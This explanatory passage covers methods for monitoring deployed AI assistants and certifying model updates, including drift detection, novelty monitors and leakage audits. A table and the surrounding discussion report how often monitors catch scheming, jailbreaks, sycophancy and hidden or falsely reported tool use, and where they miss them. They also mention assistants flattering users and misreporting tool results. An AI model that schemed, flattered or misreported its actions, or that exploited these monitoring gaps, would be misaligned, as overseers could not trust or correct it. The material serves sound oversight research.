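Most replacements for word counts use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings, such as "invoice" and "bill", get similar lists. A tool can compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, as WYSIWYT/ML did with word counts, but someone still has to choose a threshold. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) counts answers as equivalent if their similarity exceeds 0.75. Embeddings depend heavily on topic, so with such a threshold, a draft that promises a payment could count as equivalent to one that refuses it.

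A judge model, a language model that assesses texts, can make finer distinctions between outputs. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), GPT-4.1 checks whether two texts are equivalent, meaning that each follows from the other. "We'll pay" follows from "We'll pay on Friday", but not the reverse, so their meanings differ. The method links every equivalent pair and treats each set of linked texts as one meaning.

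A lenient judgement can then group texts that have different meanings. If the judge accepts "on Friday" as equivalent to "this week", and "this week" as equivalent to "in the next few days", all three go in the same group. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), an early paper on this approach, notes that its check sometimes accepts texts that aren't quite equivalent, and that the groups may depend on the order of the comparisons.

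Such groups also give a measure of how unsure the assistant is, called semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the calculation in three steps: sample several answers to the same request, group them by meaning, and measure how widely they spread across the groups. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 p(c).$$

If all ten drafts promise payment on Friday, $H$ is 0. If seven promise Friday, two promise next month and one says the owner has already paid, $H$ is about 1.16 bits, and the owner should probably look at the draft before sending it.

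Semantic entropy works on free text roughly as the confidence rule works on labels, and it misses surprise failures for the same reason. An assistant that promises the same wrong date in all ten drafts also scores 0. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes an alternative, notes that semantic entropy fails in some situations.

### Measuring how unfamiliar one input is

A tool can also look for inputs unlike those the assistant learned from, as WYSIWYT/ML's distance rule does. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) developed an influential way to do this for image classifiers in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They record how strongly each neuron responds to an input $x$ and call these values the activation trace, $\alpha(x)$. The network processes inputs with similar traces in similar ways.

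Their distance-based measure works as follows for an input that the classifier has put in class $c$:

1. Find $x_a$, the training input in class $c$ whose trace is closest to that of $x$, and measure the distance between them.
2. Starting from $x_a$, find $x_b$, the closest training input in any other class, and measure that distance too.
3. Divide the first distance by the second.

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}$$

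Suppose the assistant files a message about a patent dispute under "Accounts". The nearest training message in that folder is 6 units away, and that training message is 4 units from the nearest message in another folder. The patent message therefore scores 6/4 = 1.5. An invoice 1 unit from the same training message would score 1/4 = 0.25. The score divides by the distance to the other folder because 6 units is a small distance if the folders are 100 units apart.

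Kim and colleagues tested the measure on two collections of small images, and accuracy fell as they included more surprising images. The measure also helped find images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool the classifier. It ranked an altered image as more surprising than an ordinary one 97% to 99% of the time for handwritten digits, depending on the attack, but only 72% to 93% of the time for photographs of objects. A related measure, which estimates how rare a trace is, failed badly when applied to the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, where it rated one attack's images as less surprising than ordinary ones.

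The formula depends on classes, so it can't be applied directly to free text. Kim and colleagues used it only for classifiers, because without class boundaries an input may be far from its nearest neighbour and still lie in a well-populated region. *MetaSel* (2025) still compares it with other methods for choosing tests for models that have had further training.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) replaces it with a simpler distance for language models that choose between given options. It embeds the text describing the situation and measures the distance from that embedding to its nearest neighbours in a pool of familiar inputs. It also checks how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options and, for its smallest model, whether the choice changes when the options are reordered. A model that tends to pick the first option would fail this last check even on a familiar input.

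To measure test coverage, a developer could fill the reference pool with tested cases instead of training data. A large distance would then mean that nobody has tested anything similar. If the distance were small, it would mean only that someone has tested a similar case, possibly on an earlier version of the assistant.

### Testing the whole stream for a shift

Any busy assistant receives some unusual requests, so a single one doesn't show that the assistant's work has changed. The overall mix of requests can also be unusual even when each request looks normal. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) judges a window of traffic as a whole because it looks for people who try to copy a model by sending it many plausible queries.

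A standard way to compare two such collections is the kernel two-sample test, which uses a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applies it to embeddings. With $m$ reference texts $x_i$ and $n$ recent texts $y_j$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{mn},$$

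where $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y \rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$ is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The formula adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If last month's requests have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other, this week's do too, and the similarity between the two sets is 0.3, the result is $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about the same and the result is close to 0.

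Two groups of texts can differ slightly by chance alone, so Leong shuffles reference texts into two groups 1,000 times and calculates the discrepancy between them each time. The alarm threshold is the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

This test can detect a new language, a new topic or a change in the mix of old ones, without anyone specifying the change in advance. It doesn't identify the requests responsible or show whether the assistant handles them badly. It is also weak when the change affects few requests. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic comes from a new source and the rest stays the same, the true squared discrepancy is $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be if all the traffic came from that source. It is therefore a hundredth of that value when the new source supplies 10% of requests, and a millionth when it supplies 0.1%.

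Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, detect a shift between old and new texts by counting nearest neighbours. If the two sets are alike, the nearest neighbour of an old text will often be a new one, so an excess of old texts whose nearest neighbours are also old is a sign of a shift. They tested the method on detecting machine-written text and false statements, so it is unclear how well it would work on live requests.

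A monitor that seldom raises false alarms may also miss real shifts. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records. With its default settings, the kernel test raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly every shift in people's ages, even one of 20 years. A simpler test, which compares one column at a time, detected shifts on up to 90% of the affected days. Text embeddings have no columns as meaningful as age, so the simpler test may not outperform the kernel test on them, but a developer can check how well a monitor detects shifts by adding known ones to a copy of the traffic.

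Singh also tested the population stability index, a measure popular in industry that compares histograms. With 50 records a day, it raised false alarms on all 30 days, and with 200 a day, it did so on fewer than two. An assistant with one owner normally has small batches.

Leong's main experiment used a simpler monitor on four safety classifiers, which score how likely a text is to be harmful. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference and tracks the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In 86.8% of the trials, it raised an alarm after a shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, it needed about 40 requests on average to detect a shift.

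These results are good, but the task was easy because the shifts mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which should stand out in scores for harm. Leong points out that the experiment didn't measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. False alarms also rose 5.4-fold on more varied traffic, unless the monitor was calibrated on such traffic.

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day on independent batches, has about a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days. *SHIFT-JEV* avoids this by simulating whole streams without a shift and setting each alarm level so that at most 5% of the streams raise an alarm at any point.

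### What novelty detectors catch in conversations

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether novelty detection helps find harmful behaviour that a monitor has never seen. Commercial monitors have already learned from most known kinds of failure, so the researchers trained their own monitors on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set left out.

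They combined a safety classifier with two novelty scores. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of safe training conversations, allowing for how much these vary in each direction. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The thresholds let each monitor flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. With a model of 9 billion parameters, the monitors caught these shares of the failures:

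| Kind of failure | Safety classifier alone | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Inventing tools or hiding their errors | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
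| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The gain on sycophancy is useful because those conversations began with ordinary prompts and only the replies were unusual. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can therefore find some failures that an input monitor can't. But the combined monitor missed almost every false report about a tool, the kind of behaviour Williams and colleagues saw in their booking experiment.

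Feng and colleagues attribute part of this to the length of the input. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in an otherwise ordinary exchange barely change it. A network may also give very different conversations similar internal representations if its training never required it to tell them apart.

The researchers also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the classifier with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 of these conversations to the reference data cut this to 7.6%. This correction needs little data, but it is only sound if someone who reads Swahili has confirmed that the replies were fine. It may also make the classifier treat later Swahili conversations as familiar, including any that the assistant handles badly.

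Changes within a single conversation are hard to detect because people often change the subject. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) tests a detector for the point where a chat turns into a suspicious request. When the detector compared new messages with earlier ones in the same chat, it raised false alarms in 99% of the chats with no such turn. Comparing new messages with a fixed reference of normal messages worked better. The detector then caught 93% of the 316 chats with a turn, usually within two messages, but still raised false alarms in 35% of the 84 chats without one.

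*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports even weaker results. In a replay of recorded sessions, with false alarms limited to 5%, the best setting detected 6.7% of the changes, hardly more than chance. In the same study, alarm rules developed on GPT-4o-mini were applied unchanged to two other models. One rule detected 6 of 18 changed dialogues on the first of these models and 1 of 18 on the second. Another detected 11 of 18 on the first and 16 of 18 on the second, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 unchanged dialogues. An alarm tuned on one model may need retuning when an update replaces that model.

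### Checking whether tests resemble live requests

A developer can also compare the test set with the requests that users send. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft does this for an assistant that creates and edits office documents. Software inside the protected system describes each request along 21 dimensions, such as intent, tone, language and length, and engineers see only the totals, not the private requests themselves.

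For each dimension, let $d$ be the distance between the live requests and the test set, and $\bar d$ the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the categories. The alignment score is

$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{\bar d}\right).$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the test set is no closer than a random one. The overall score is an average that gives less weight to dimensions that largely repeat others.

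For creating Excel files, the test set that staff assembled by hand scored only 0.284. A new set of about 1,000 artificial requests, which a program sampled from the live totals, scored 0.917. A judge model rated the assistant's accuracy on a five-point scale, giving it 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old tests made the assistant look better than it was.

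That reading is plausible, but a language model wrote the new requests, and they may be harder for other reasons. Their high alignment is unsurprising, since the score uses the same statistics that produced them. A shift can go unnoticed if the 21 dimensions don't capture it. In one check, the software often labelled rarer emotions such as uncertainty as neutral, so it might miss a rise in the number of unsure users.

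Other researchers measure how much of the assistant's instructions the tests cover. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes this for models that write code, and uses a language model to work out which requirements in a prompt the tests address. For example, the mail assistant's instructions might forbid it to promise a payment date without asking the owner. If no test involves a payment date, that requirement is not covered. This measure can reveal gaps in the tests for written rules, but not habits the assistant has picked up from feedback.

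Neuron coverage instead measures how much of a network's range of internal activity the tests trigger. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compared several versions on language models. One version, based on variance, can fall when testers add inputs very similar to existing ones, and a variant of it depends on the order of the tests. Four other versions consistently ranked test sets as the researchers expected. But an owner can't use even a sensible ranking of test sets to decide which of the assistant's replies to trust.

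### How many alarms are real

Failures are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests and gets 100 of them wrong in ways that no test covers. A detector catches 80% of these, which is 80 requests, and falsely flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 requests. The reviewers receive 1,079 alarms, and the share that are real is

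$$\frac{80}{80+999} \approx 7.4\%.$$

At three minutes per alarm, the review takes about 54 hours, and 20 failures still go unnoticed. The false alarm rate matters most here:

| Failures caught | False alarm rate | Alarms | Real alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1,079 | 80 (7.4%) | 20 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 180 | 80 (44%) | 20 |
| 39.2% | 1% | 1,038 | 39 (3.8%) | 61 |

The last row uses the average detection rate of Feng and colleagues' combined monitor on the seven new kinds of failure. The false alarm rate is for familiar conversations, and a new kind of harmless request can make it much higher. If 1,000 of the requests were harmless ones in Swahili, the monitor would flag about 980 of them, nearly doubling the reviewers' work.

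A detector is still far better than random checks when 7.4% of its alarms are real. Reviewers would find about 80 failures in 1,079 flagged requests, compared with about one in 1,079 random requests. That could easily justify the cost for a company with paid reviewers. But an owner whose assistant handles 100 requests a day would see about one alarm a day and a real one every 12 or 13 days, so she may well stop looking before the first real one.

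### Familiar requests can go wrong after an update

The alarm arithmetic assumes that the detector responds to the failures at all, but novelty is only loosely related to error. The Swahili conversations were unfamiliar to the monitor, yet the replies were harmless translations. A capable language model can often handle a request unlike anything in its tests because it has learned from much more text than any tester has checked.

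The size of a shift in user prompts is also a poor guide to how much it harms performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* compared prompts from different regions and from groups of users who differed in when they joined and how much they used the service. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, prompts from different regions scored 0.05, prompts from different user groups 0.61, and random samples 0.96. The paper then trained small models on one region or group and tested them on another. A judge model preferred the answers of models trained on the same region as the test prompts 88% of the time. For user groups the figure was 87%, so the shift did about as much harm despite being much smaller.

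An assistant's replies can get worse after an update even if the requests stay the same. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the model flattered people who were asking the same kinds of questions as the week before. A monitor that looks only at requests, using a fixed embedding model, gives the same result for a given request before and after an update, so no tuning will let it detect such a change. Activation traces from the assistant itself may change, but then the developer has to rebuild the reference they are compared with, and a changed trace doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer.

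A developer therefore needs to monitor outputs as well, and to compare how the old and new versions respond to the same requests, allowing for ordinary differences between runs. Customers who build on another company's model need to do this too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found dozens of unexplained changes in such services by tracking their outputs.

The right answer can change while the requests and replies stay the same, as when the ethnographer Adam redefines a category. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes this as a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose the owner's company starts paying suppliers after 60 days instead of 30. The assistant receives the usual questions and drafts the usual replies, which now give the wrong payment date, and no comparison with past traffic would flag them.

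## How can a developer show where an update changed behaviour?

A developer can run the assistant version now in service (the *incumbent*) and the updated version proposed to replace it (the *candidate*) on the same requests, then list every decision that differs. If a mail assistant's candidate files 40 of last month's 1,000 messages differently from the incumbent, the owner's earlier judgements don't apply to those 40 decisions. It is harder to show from a sample that the candidate changed what the developer meant to change and little else.

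### What the usual checks miss

Developers often rerun a regression set, a fixed collection of inputs with known right answers, before each release. This can show that an old fault has come back, but it provides no direct evidence about inputs outside the set. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, adds that a fixed set can't reflect current traffic and becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who tries ten candidates and releases the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck on those questions.

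Developers can also measure the disagreement rate, the share of decisions that differ between the two versions. They don't need to know the right answers, so they can measure it on live requests, but it is a poor guide to harm. Balachandran made hundreds of controlled updates to small classifiers. Retraining on data with 30% wrong labels typically changed 1.5% of decisions and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while some harmless retraining changed up to 5% of decisions. A crude form of compression changed 15% and lowered accuracy by 14 points.

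A *negative flip* is an input that the current version gets right and the updated version gets wrong. To count negative flips, a developer needs to know the correct answers, and the count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) compared a public version of Llama 3.1, adapted to Russian, with the original model on English questions. The adapted model gave a different answer to 14.1% of the questions: 5.1% were negative flips, 5.4% went from wrong to right, and 3.6% went from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have seen little sign of these changes.

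### Identical models also disagree

Some differences between two versions have nothing to do with the update. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch size slightly alters the rounding in a model's calculations. Usama and Qadir ran unchanged models twice with different batches and counted how often the result changed:

| Type of output | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
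| Letter chosen in a multiple-choice question | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Meaning of a short factual answer | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Final number in a maths problem | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Substance of an open-ended chat reply | 21.4% | 11.4% |

For multiple-choice questions, nearly all these changes occurred when the top two options had close scores. Suppose the assistant scores "Accounts" 0.1 higher than "Newsletters". If rounding can move each score by up to 0.06, their order may reverse, but rounding can't reverse a lead of more than 0.12. For the same reason, small updates mainly change answers when the top scores are close.

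A developer can remove this noise by running both versions with identical batches. In that set-up, an update with no effect changed no answers to the maths and factual questions. But tiny random changes to the weights still altered about as many maths answers as re-batching had. Almost any retraining will therefore change some long answers for no meaningful reason.

### Declaring a region before training

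Usama and Qadir propose that, before training an update, the developer declare which requests it should affect. They call this set of requests a *declared change envelope*. The developer can define it with a rule ("mail from this supplier"), a description that a fixed judge model applies to each request, or a score with a fixed threshold. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text.

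After training, the developer runs the candidate alongside the incumbent on the same requests. Every decision that changes outside the region counts as leakage. If $E$ is the region, the leakage is

$$\lambda = P(\text{the decision changes} \mid \text{the request is outside } E).$$

The comparison needs no right answers, because it only checks whether two outputs match.

A limit on total change can't do the same job. One of the updates in the study taught a model an organisation's rule that science and technology news belongs under "Business". If $m$ is the share of requests inside the region and $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ the share of decisions that change there, the total share of changed decisions is

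$$\phi = m\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\lambda.$$

News classification made up 8.9% of requests, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone amount to $0.089 \times 0.237 \approx 2.1\%$ of all decisions, so a 2% limit on total change would reject the update even if it changed nothing outside news classification. A 5% limit would allow it, but would also allow an update that made none of its intended changes and altered almost 5.5% of the decisions on other requests.

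The developer has to fix the region before training. Otherwise, they could draw it around whatever changed and report no leakage. They also have to report its size, because a region that covers all requests has no leakage by definition. The hash proves when the developer chose the region, but not that the choice was sensible. Regulators who approve changes in advance would need this kind of evidence.

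### How many requests a certificate needs

The developer takes out-of-scope requests in random order and counts the changed decisions. After $t$ requests with $S$ changes, Usama and Qadir calculate the following for each possible leakage rate $p$:

$$M_t(p) = \frac{B(1+S,\;1+t-S)}{p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the observed sequence if the leakage rate is $p$. The numerator, a beta function, is the average of that probability over all rates from 0 to 1. A large $M_t(p)$ therefore means that $p$ fits the data much worse than other rates do. The method rules out $p$ once $M_t(p)$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error probability. It certifies the update once it has ruled out every rate above the tolerance.

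If $p$ is the true rate, $M_t(p)$ starts at 1 and neither rises nor falls on average. By a standard result, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every request and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, while keeping the probability of error at or below 5%.

Suppose the developer observes no changes at all. The numerator is then $1/(t+1)$, and the method can certify leakage below 5% once

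$$(t+1)\cdot 0.95^{t} \le 0.05.$$

The left-hand side is 0.0503 after 157 requests and 0.0481 after 158, so 158 unlabelled requests are enough for a tolerance of 5%. For a tolerance of 2%, 451 are needed. A developer who fixed the sample size in advance and looked only once would need 59 requests for the 5% tolerance. The other 99 allow the developer to look at any time, without choosing a tolerance beforehand.

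Repeatedly recalculating a bound designed for a single check makes it more likely to wrongly certify an update. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated a standard bound after every five requests, and it wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2% limit. Their own method wrongly certified 0.05%. A third test, which requires a fixed tolerance, wrongly certified 3.3% and needed fewer than half as many requests when leakage was well below the limit.

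Real audits usually take longer than the minimum. If 0.7% of decisions change through re-batching alone, about two in three samples of 158 requests will contain at least one change, even if the update has no effect. An audit also needs more requests as leakage approaches the tolerance. With a true leakage of 1% and a tolerance of 2%, the typical simulated audit needed 2,340 requests, which would take more than three weeks to collect from an assistant that handles 100 messages a day.

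### Most updates changed far more than their scope

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. They trained most updates with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Besides the news rule, which they call the policy update, they trained one update on 2,000 medical exam questions and another on 2,000 legal ones.

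| Update and model | Requests in scope | Decisions changed inside | Decisions changed outside (leakage) | Share of all changes that fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Medical, Llama | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Legal, Qwen | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Legal, Llama | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Policy, Qwen | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
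| Policy, Llama | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that such updates changed were inside the declared scope. If the policy update had changed decisions at random, 8.9% of the changes would have been inside its scope. The actual share was barely higher than that on Qwen and slightly lower on Llama.

After the policy update, both models refiled about 83% of the science and technology articles as business, as intended. But they had also partly learned to choose the letter C, because "Business" was always option C in the training data and "Science/Technology" was always option D. Switches to C made up 82% to 84% of the out-of-scope changes. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. A regression set containing only news articles could not have shown how far the bias toward C extended.

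Accuracy on out-of-scope questions fell by 7 to 11 points after the policy update, so an ordinary accuracy test on those questions would have caught the drop. The medical and legal updates were harder to spot because they changed out-of-scope accuracy by at most 1.3 points, even though 7% to 13% of out-of-scope decisions switched between right and wrong.

A judge model that read the update's stated scope did about as well as chance at predicting where the update would leak, and so did a measure of similarity to the training data. Close calls were a much better guide for the medical and legal updates. A pilot run with a quarter of the training steps predicted the changed decisions well in seven of eight cases. A developer could use such a pilot to decide what to test first. Enlarging the declared region to match the forecast is less attractive, because keeping leakage to 5% would have meant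 declaring 19% to 40% of all requests.

### Keeping an update inside its scope

Leakage rises with how far the candidate's probabilities move away from the incumbent's on out-of-scope requests. Usama and Qadir measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_1(y)},$$

where $p_0(y)$ and $p_1(y)$ are the probabilities that the incumbent and the candidate give to answer $y$. The divergence is 0 if they are identical. Across 256 trained variants, its average had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage.

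Part of this correlation is built in, because a decision can't change unless the probabilities do. If the incumbent's top answer leads the runner-up by $g$, the decision can change only if the divergence is at least $g^2/2$. Suppose the assistant gives "Accounts" 60% and "Newsletters" 30%. The lead is 0.3, so the divergence has to reach 0.045. With 90% and 10%, it has to reach 0.32. The same average divergence can therefore cause more or less leakage, depending on whether it falls on inputs where the top two answers have similar probabilities.

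The developer can apply this rule to requests collected before training and measure the share that diverge enough to change the decision. That share was below 10% for 99 variants, and 93 of them leaked less than 5% in the audit. The developer can therefore use this check to reject poor candidates early with little effort.

To reduce the divergence, Usama and Qadir used *anchoring*. During training, the model also sees ordinary unlabelled requests, and a penalty discourages it from departing from the incumbent's probabilities on them:

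$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_1(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training objective, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, leakage on Qwen fell from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.6% for the policy update. On Llama, it fell from 15.9% to 5.2% for the medical update and from 30.5% to 2.7% for the policy update. Both models still learned the news rule.

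None of the medical, legal or policy LoRA updates earned a 5% certificate without anchoring. With anchoring, and a higher $\beta$ where necessary, these updates earned one on both models after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled requests. Retrained copies passed again on questions the researchers had set aside until the end.

Other remedies worked less well. Applying only a quarter of the weight change reduced leakage to between 4.4% and 7.5%, but it also cut the share of articles that the policy update refiled from 83% to between 36% and 45%. A similar penalty on general chat text barely helped, because those texts had a different format from the multiple-choice questions.

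Anchoring can also reduce the benefit of an update. On a larger set of medical questions, the ordinary medical update raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while anchored versions raised it by 1.5 to 2.2 points. Llama's gain from the ordinary update was smaller, and anchoring did not reduce it.

Anchoring trains the model on almost the same quantity that the audit measures, much as OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score and then tested it for sycophancy. Usama and Qadir guarded against this overlap better than OpenAI did. They audited requests the model had not trained on, and also checked the models' written answers instead of the letters that the training had targeted. Anchored models changed 1.6% to 3.4% of these answers, and five of the six updates still earned a certificate.

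It is less clear whether anchoring would work as well in a live service. The training and audit questions came from the same pool, which favours the method. Seven of eight strongly anchored updates still passed when the researchers audited topics left out of the anchoring, but the question format stayed the same. On a third model, Mistral-7B, no version passed reliably. The paper is a recent preprint, and most of its evidence comes from benchmark questions, so a developer should expect to repeat the measurements on their own traffic.

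### Chat replies, small topics and long sequences

The method failed on open-ended chat. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 opening messages from real conversations, and another language model judged whether each reply had the same substance as the incumbent's. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51% of the replies. Anchored updates changed far fewer, 23% to 25% on Qwen and 28% to 36% on Llama. But re-batching the unchanged models had already altered 21% of replies on Qwen and 11% on Llama, so the method could not certify any update at 5% or even 10%.

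Long replies are unstable because each word depends on the words before it, so a small early difference can change the rest of the reply. The judge may also have counted some harmless rewording as a change, since the researchers did not compare its verdicts with people's. They suggest using software whose results don't depend on batching, or certifying only the amount of change above the normal noise.

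They also suggest reducing each reply to a decision, which seems the most practical option for the mail assistant. Its developer could record whether a draft promises a payment and ignore the wording. The certificate would then cover only that decision.

A certificate for one kind of output can be misleading about another. Training a small Qwen model to solve maths problems changed only 3.4% of its out-of-scope multiple-choice answers, which was low enough for a 5% certificate. But it changed the substance of 36% of its short factual answers, compared with 6% from re-batching.

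A low average can hide large changes in a small group of requests. In another experiment, the researchers used anchoring while teaching Qwen 400 false facts. Overall leakage was only 5.3%, but the model changed its answers to 89% of the questions about the same kind of fact for other subjects. If messages about payments make up 4% of the out-of-scope mail, an update could change every decision about them and still be within the limit of a 5% certificate. The developer should certify such groups separately.

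Leakage can also build up over many updates. If $\ell_t$ is the share of all requests that update $t$ changes outside its region, then after $T$ updates

$$P(\text{changed since the original, outside all regions}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t.$$

If each update adds 5%, the sum reaches 100% after 20 updates, and the guarantee is then meaningless. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, that would take about four days.

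The sum is a worst case, because later updates may change the same decisions again or change them back. After four anchored updates, the sum gave upper limits of 12.0% on Qwen and 17.6% on Llama. Comparing the latest version directly with the original gave much tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. A developer who updates often should therefore keep an old version and regularly audit the latest one against it.

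### Testing whether the changes help

A leakage certificate shows where an update changed behaviour, but not whether the change helped. A candidate that gets every decision inside its region wrong could still pass. Improvements outside the region also count as leakage, and anchoring tends to remove them along with the harmful changes.

Balachandran addresses the question of harm with a method called DISCERN. It tests whether the candidate is less accurate than the incumbent by more than a set tolerance. If both versions give the same answer to a request, they are both right or both wrong, so that request can't affect the difference in accuracy. With $\Delta$ as the loss of accuracy and $\rho$ as the disagreement rate,

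$$|\Delta| \le \rho.$$

If the old and new versions disagree on 0.6% of messages, accuracy can't fall by more than 0.6 percentage points, even if every change is a mistake. If the developer tolerates a drop of one point, DISCERN can approve such an update without human judgement once it has processed enough messages to estimate the disagreement rate reliably.

When the disagreement rate is higher, reviewers judge only the messages on which the versions differ. Suppose the versions differ on 50 of 1,000 messages. If the candidate is right on 20 of them, the incumbent on 26 and neither on 4, the candidate's accuracy is 0.6 percentage points lower in that sample. The tool can also send a random half of the 50 to reviewers and count each verdict twice. Like the leakage method, DISCERN lets the developer check the results continuously.

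The choice of which messages to judge must not depend on whether the answer was wrong. Balachandran warns that sending cases to reviewers because users complained would invalidate the guarantee. Owners mostly correct mistakes they notice, so an adaptive assistant's ordinary feedback can't replace the random sample.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of small classifiers and 70 pairs of language models fine-tuned to classify text. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no human judgements. When the two versions disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the typical audit needed 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 when people judged every sampled input. In the main tests, DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of 660 audits of updates that had lost at least two points of accuracy, and raised no false alarms.

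The 56% figure depends heavily on which updates were tested. Many were light retrainings or compressions of simple classifiers that changed almost no decisions, whereas the fine-tuned language models, which had at most 1.4 billion parameters, gave different outputs from their predecessors on up to 31% of inputs. DISCERN's guarantees don't cover open-ended replies that a judge has to score, so DISCERN could not have certified the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

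An owner who judges about 55 messages in ten minutes, like the participants in the WYSIWYT/ML study, would need about an hour to judge 327 messages. A company could spend that time on a shared model, but few owners would spend it on their own assistant after each update. Small losses can also accumulate across updates. Balachandran's method can keep the risk of a wrong verdict low across an unlimited series of updates, but each correct approval still allows a loss just below the tolerance. If the tolerance is one point, ten correct approvals could allow a total loss of nearly ten points in the worst case.

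An average gain can also hide a loss for one group. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) divides the data into slices, such as languages or types of request, and sets a limit on how far the score may fall in any of them. If there isn't enough evidence, the developer keeps the current model. DISCERN can also give a separate verdict for each slice.

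Keeping the incumbent by default matters most when data is scarce. Suppose the incumbent handles 18 of 20 legal messages correctly and the candidate handles 16. The difference could easily be due to chance, so a rule that blocks only statistically significant losses would release the candidate. Zhang and colleagues require evidence that any loss is below the limit, which 20 messages can't provide. Their rule is safer, but it may block many good updates if some slices are small. They also use separate data for choosing a candidate and certifying it, so a candidate chosen from ten because of lucky results isn't certified on those same results.

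| Method | What it can show | Human judgements needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared change envelope | Few decisions changed outside the region | None | Mistakes inside the region |
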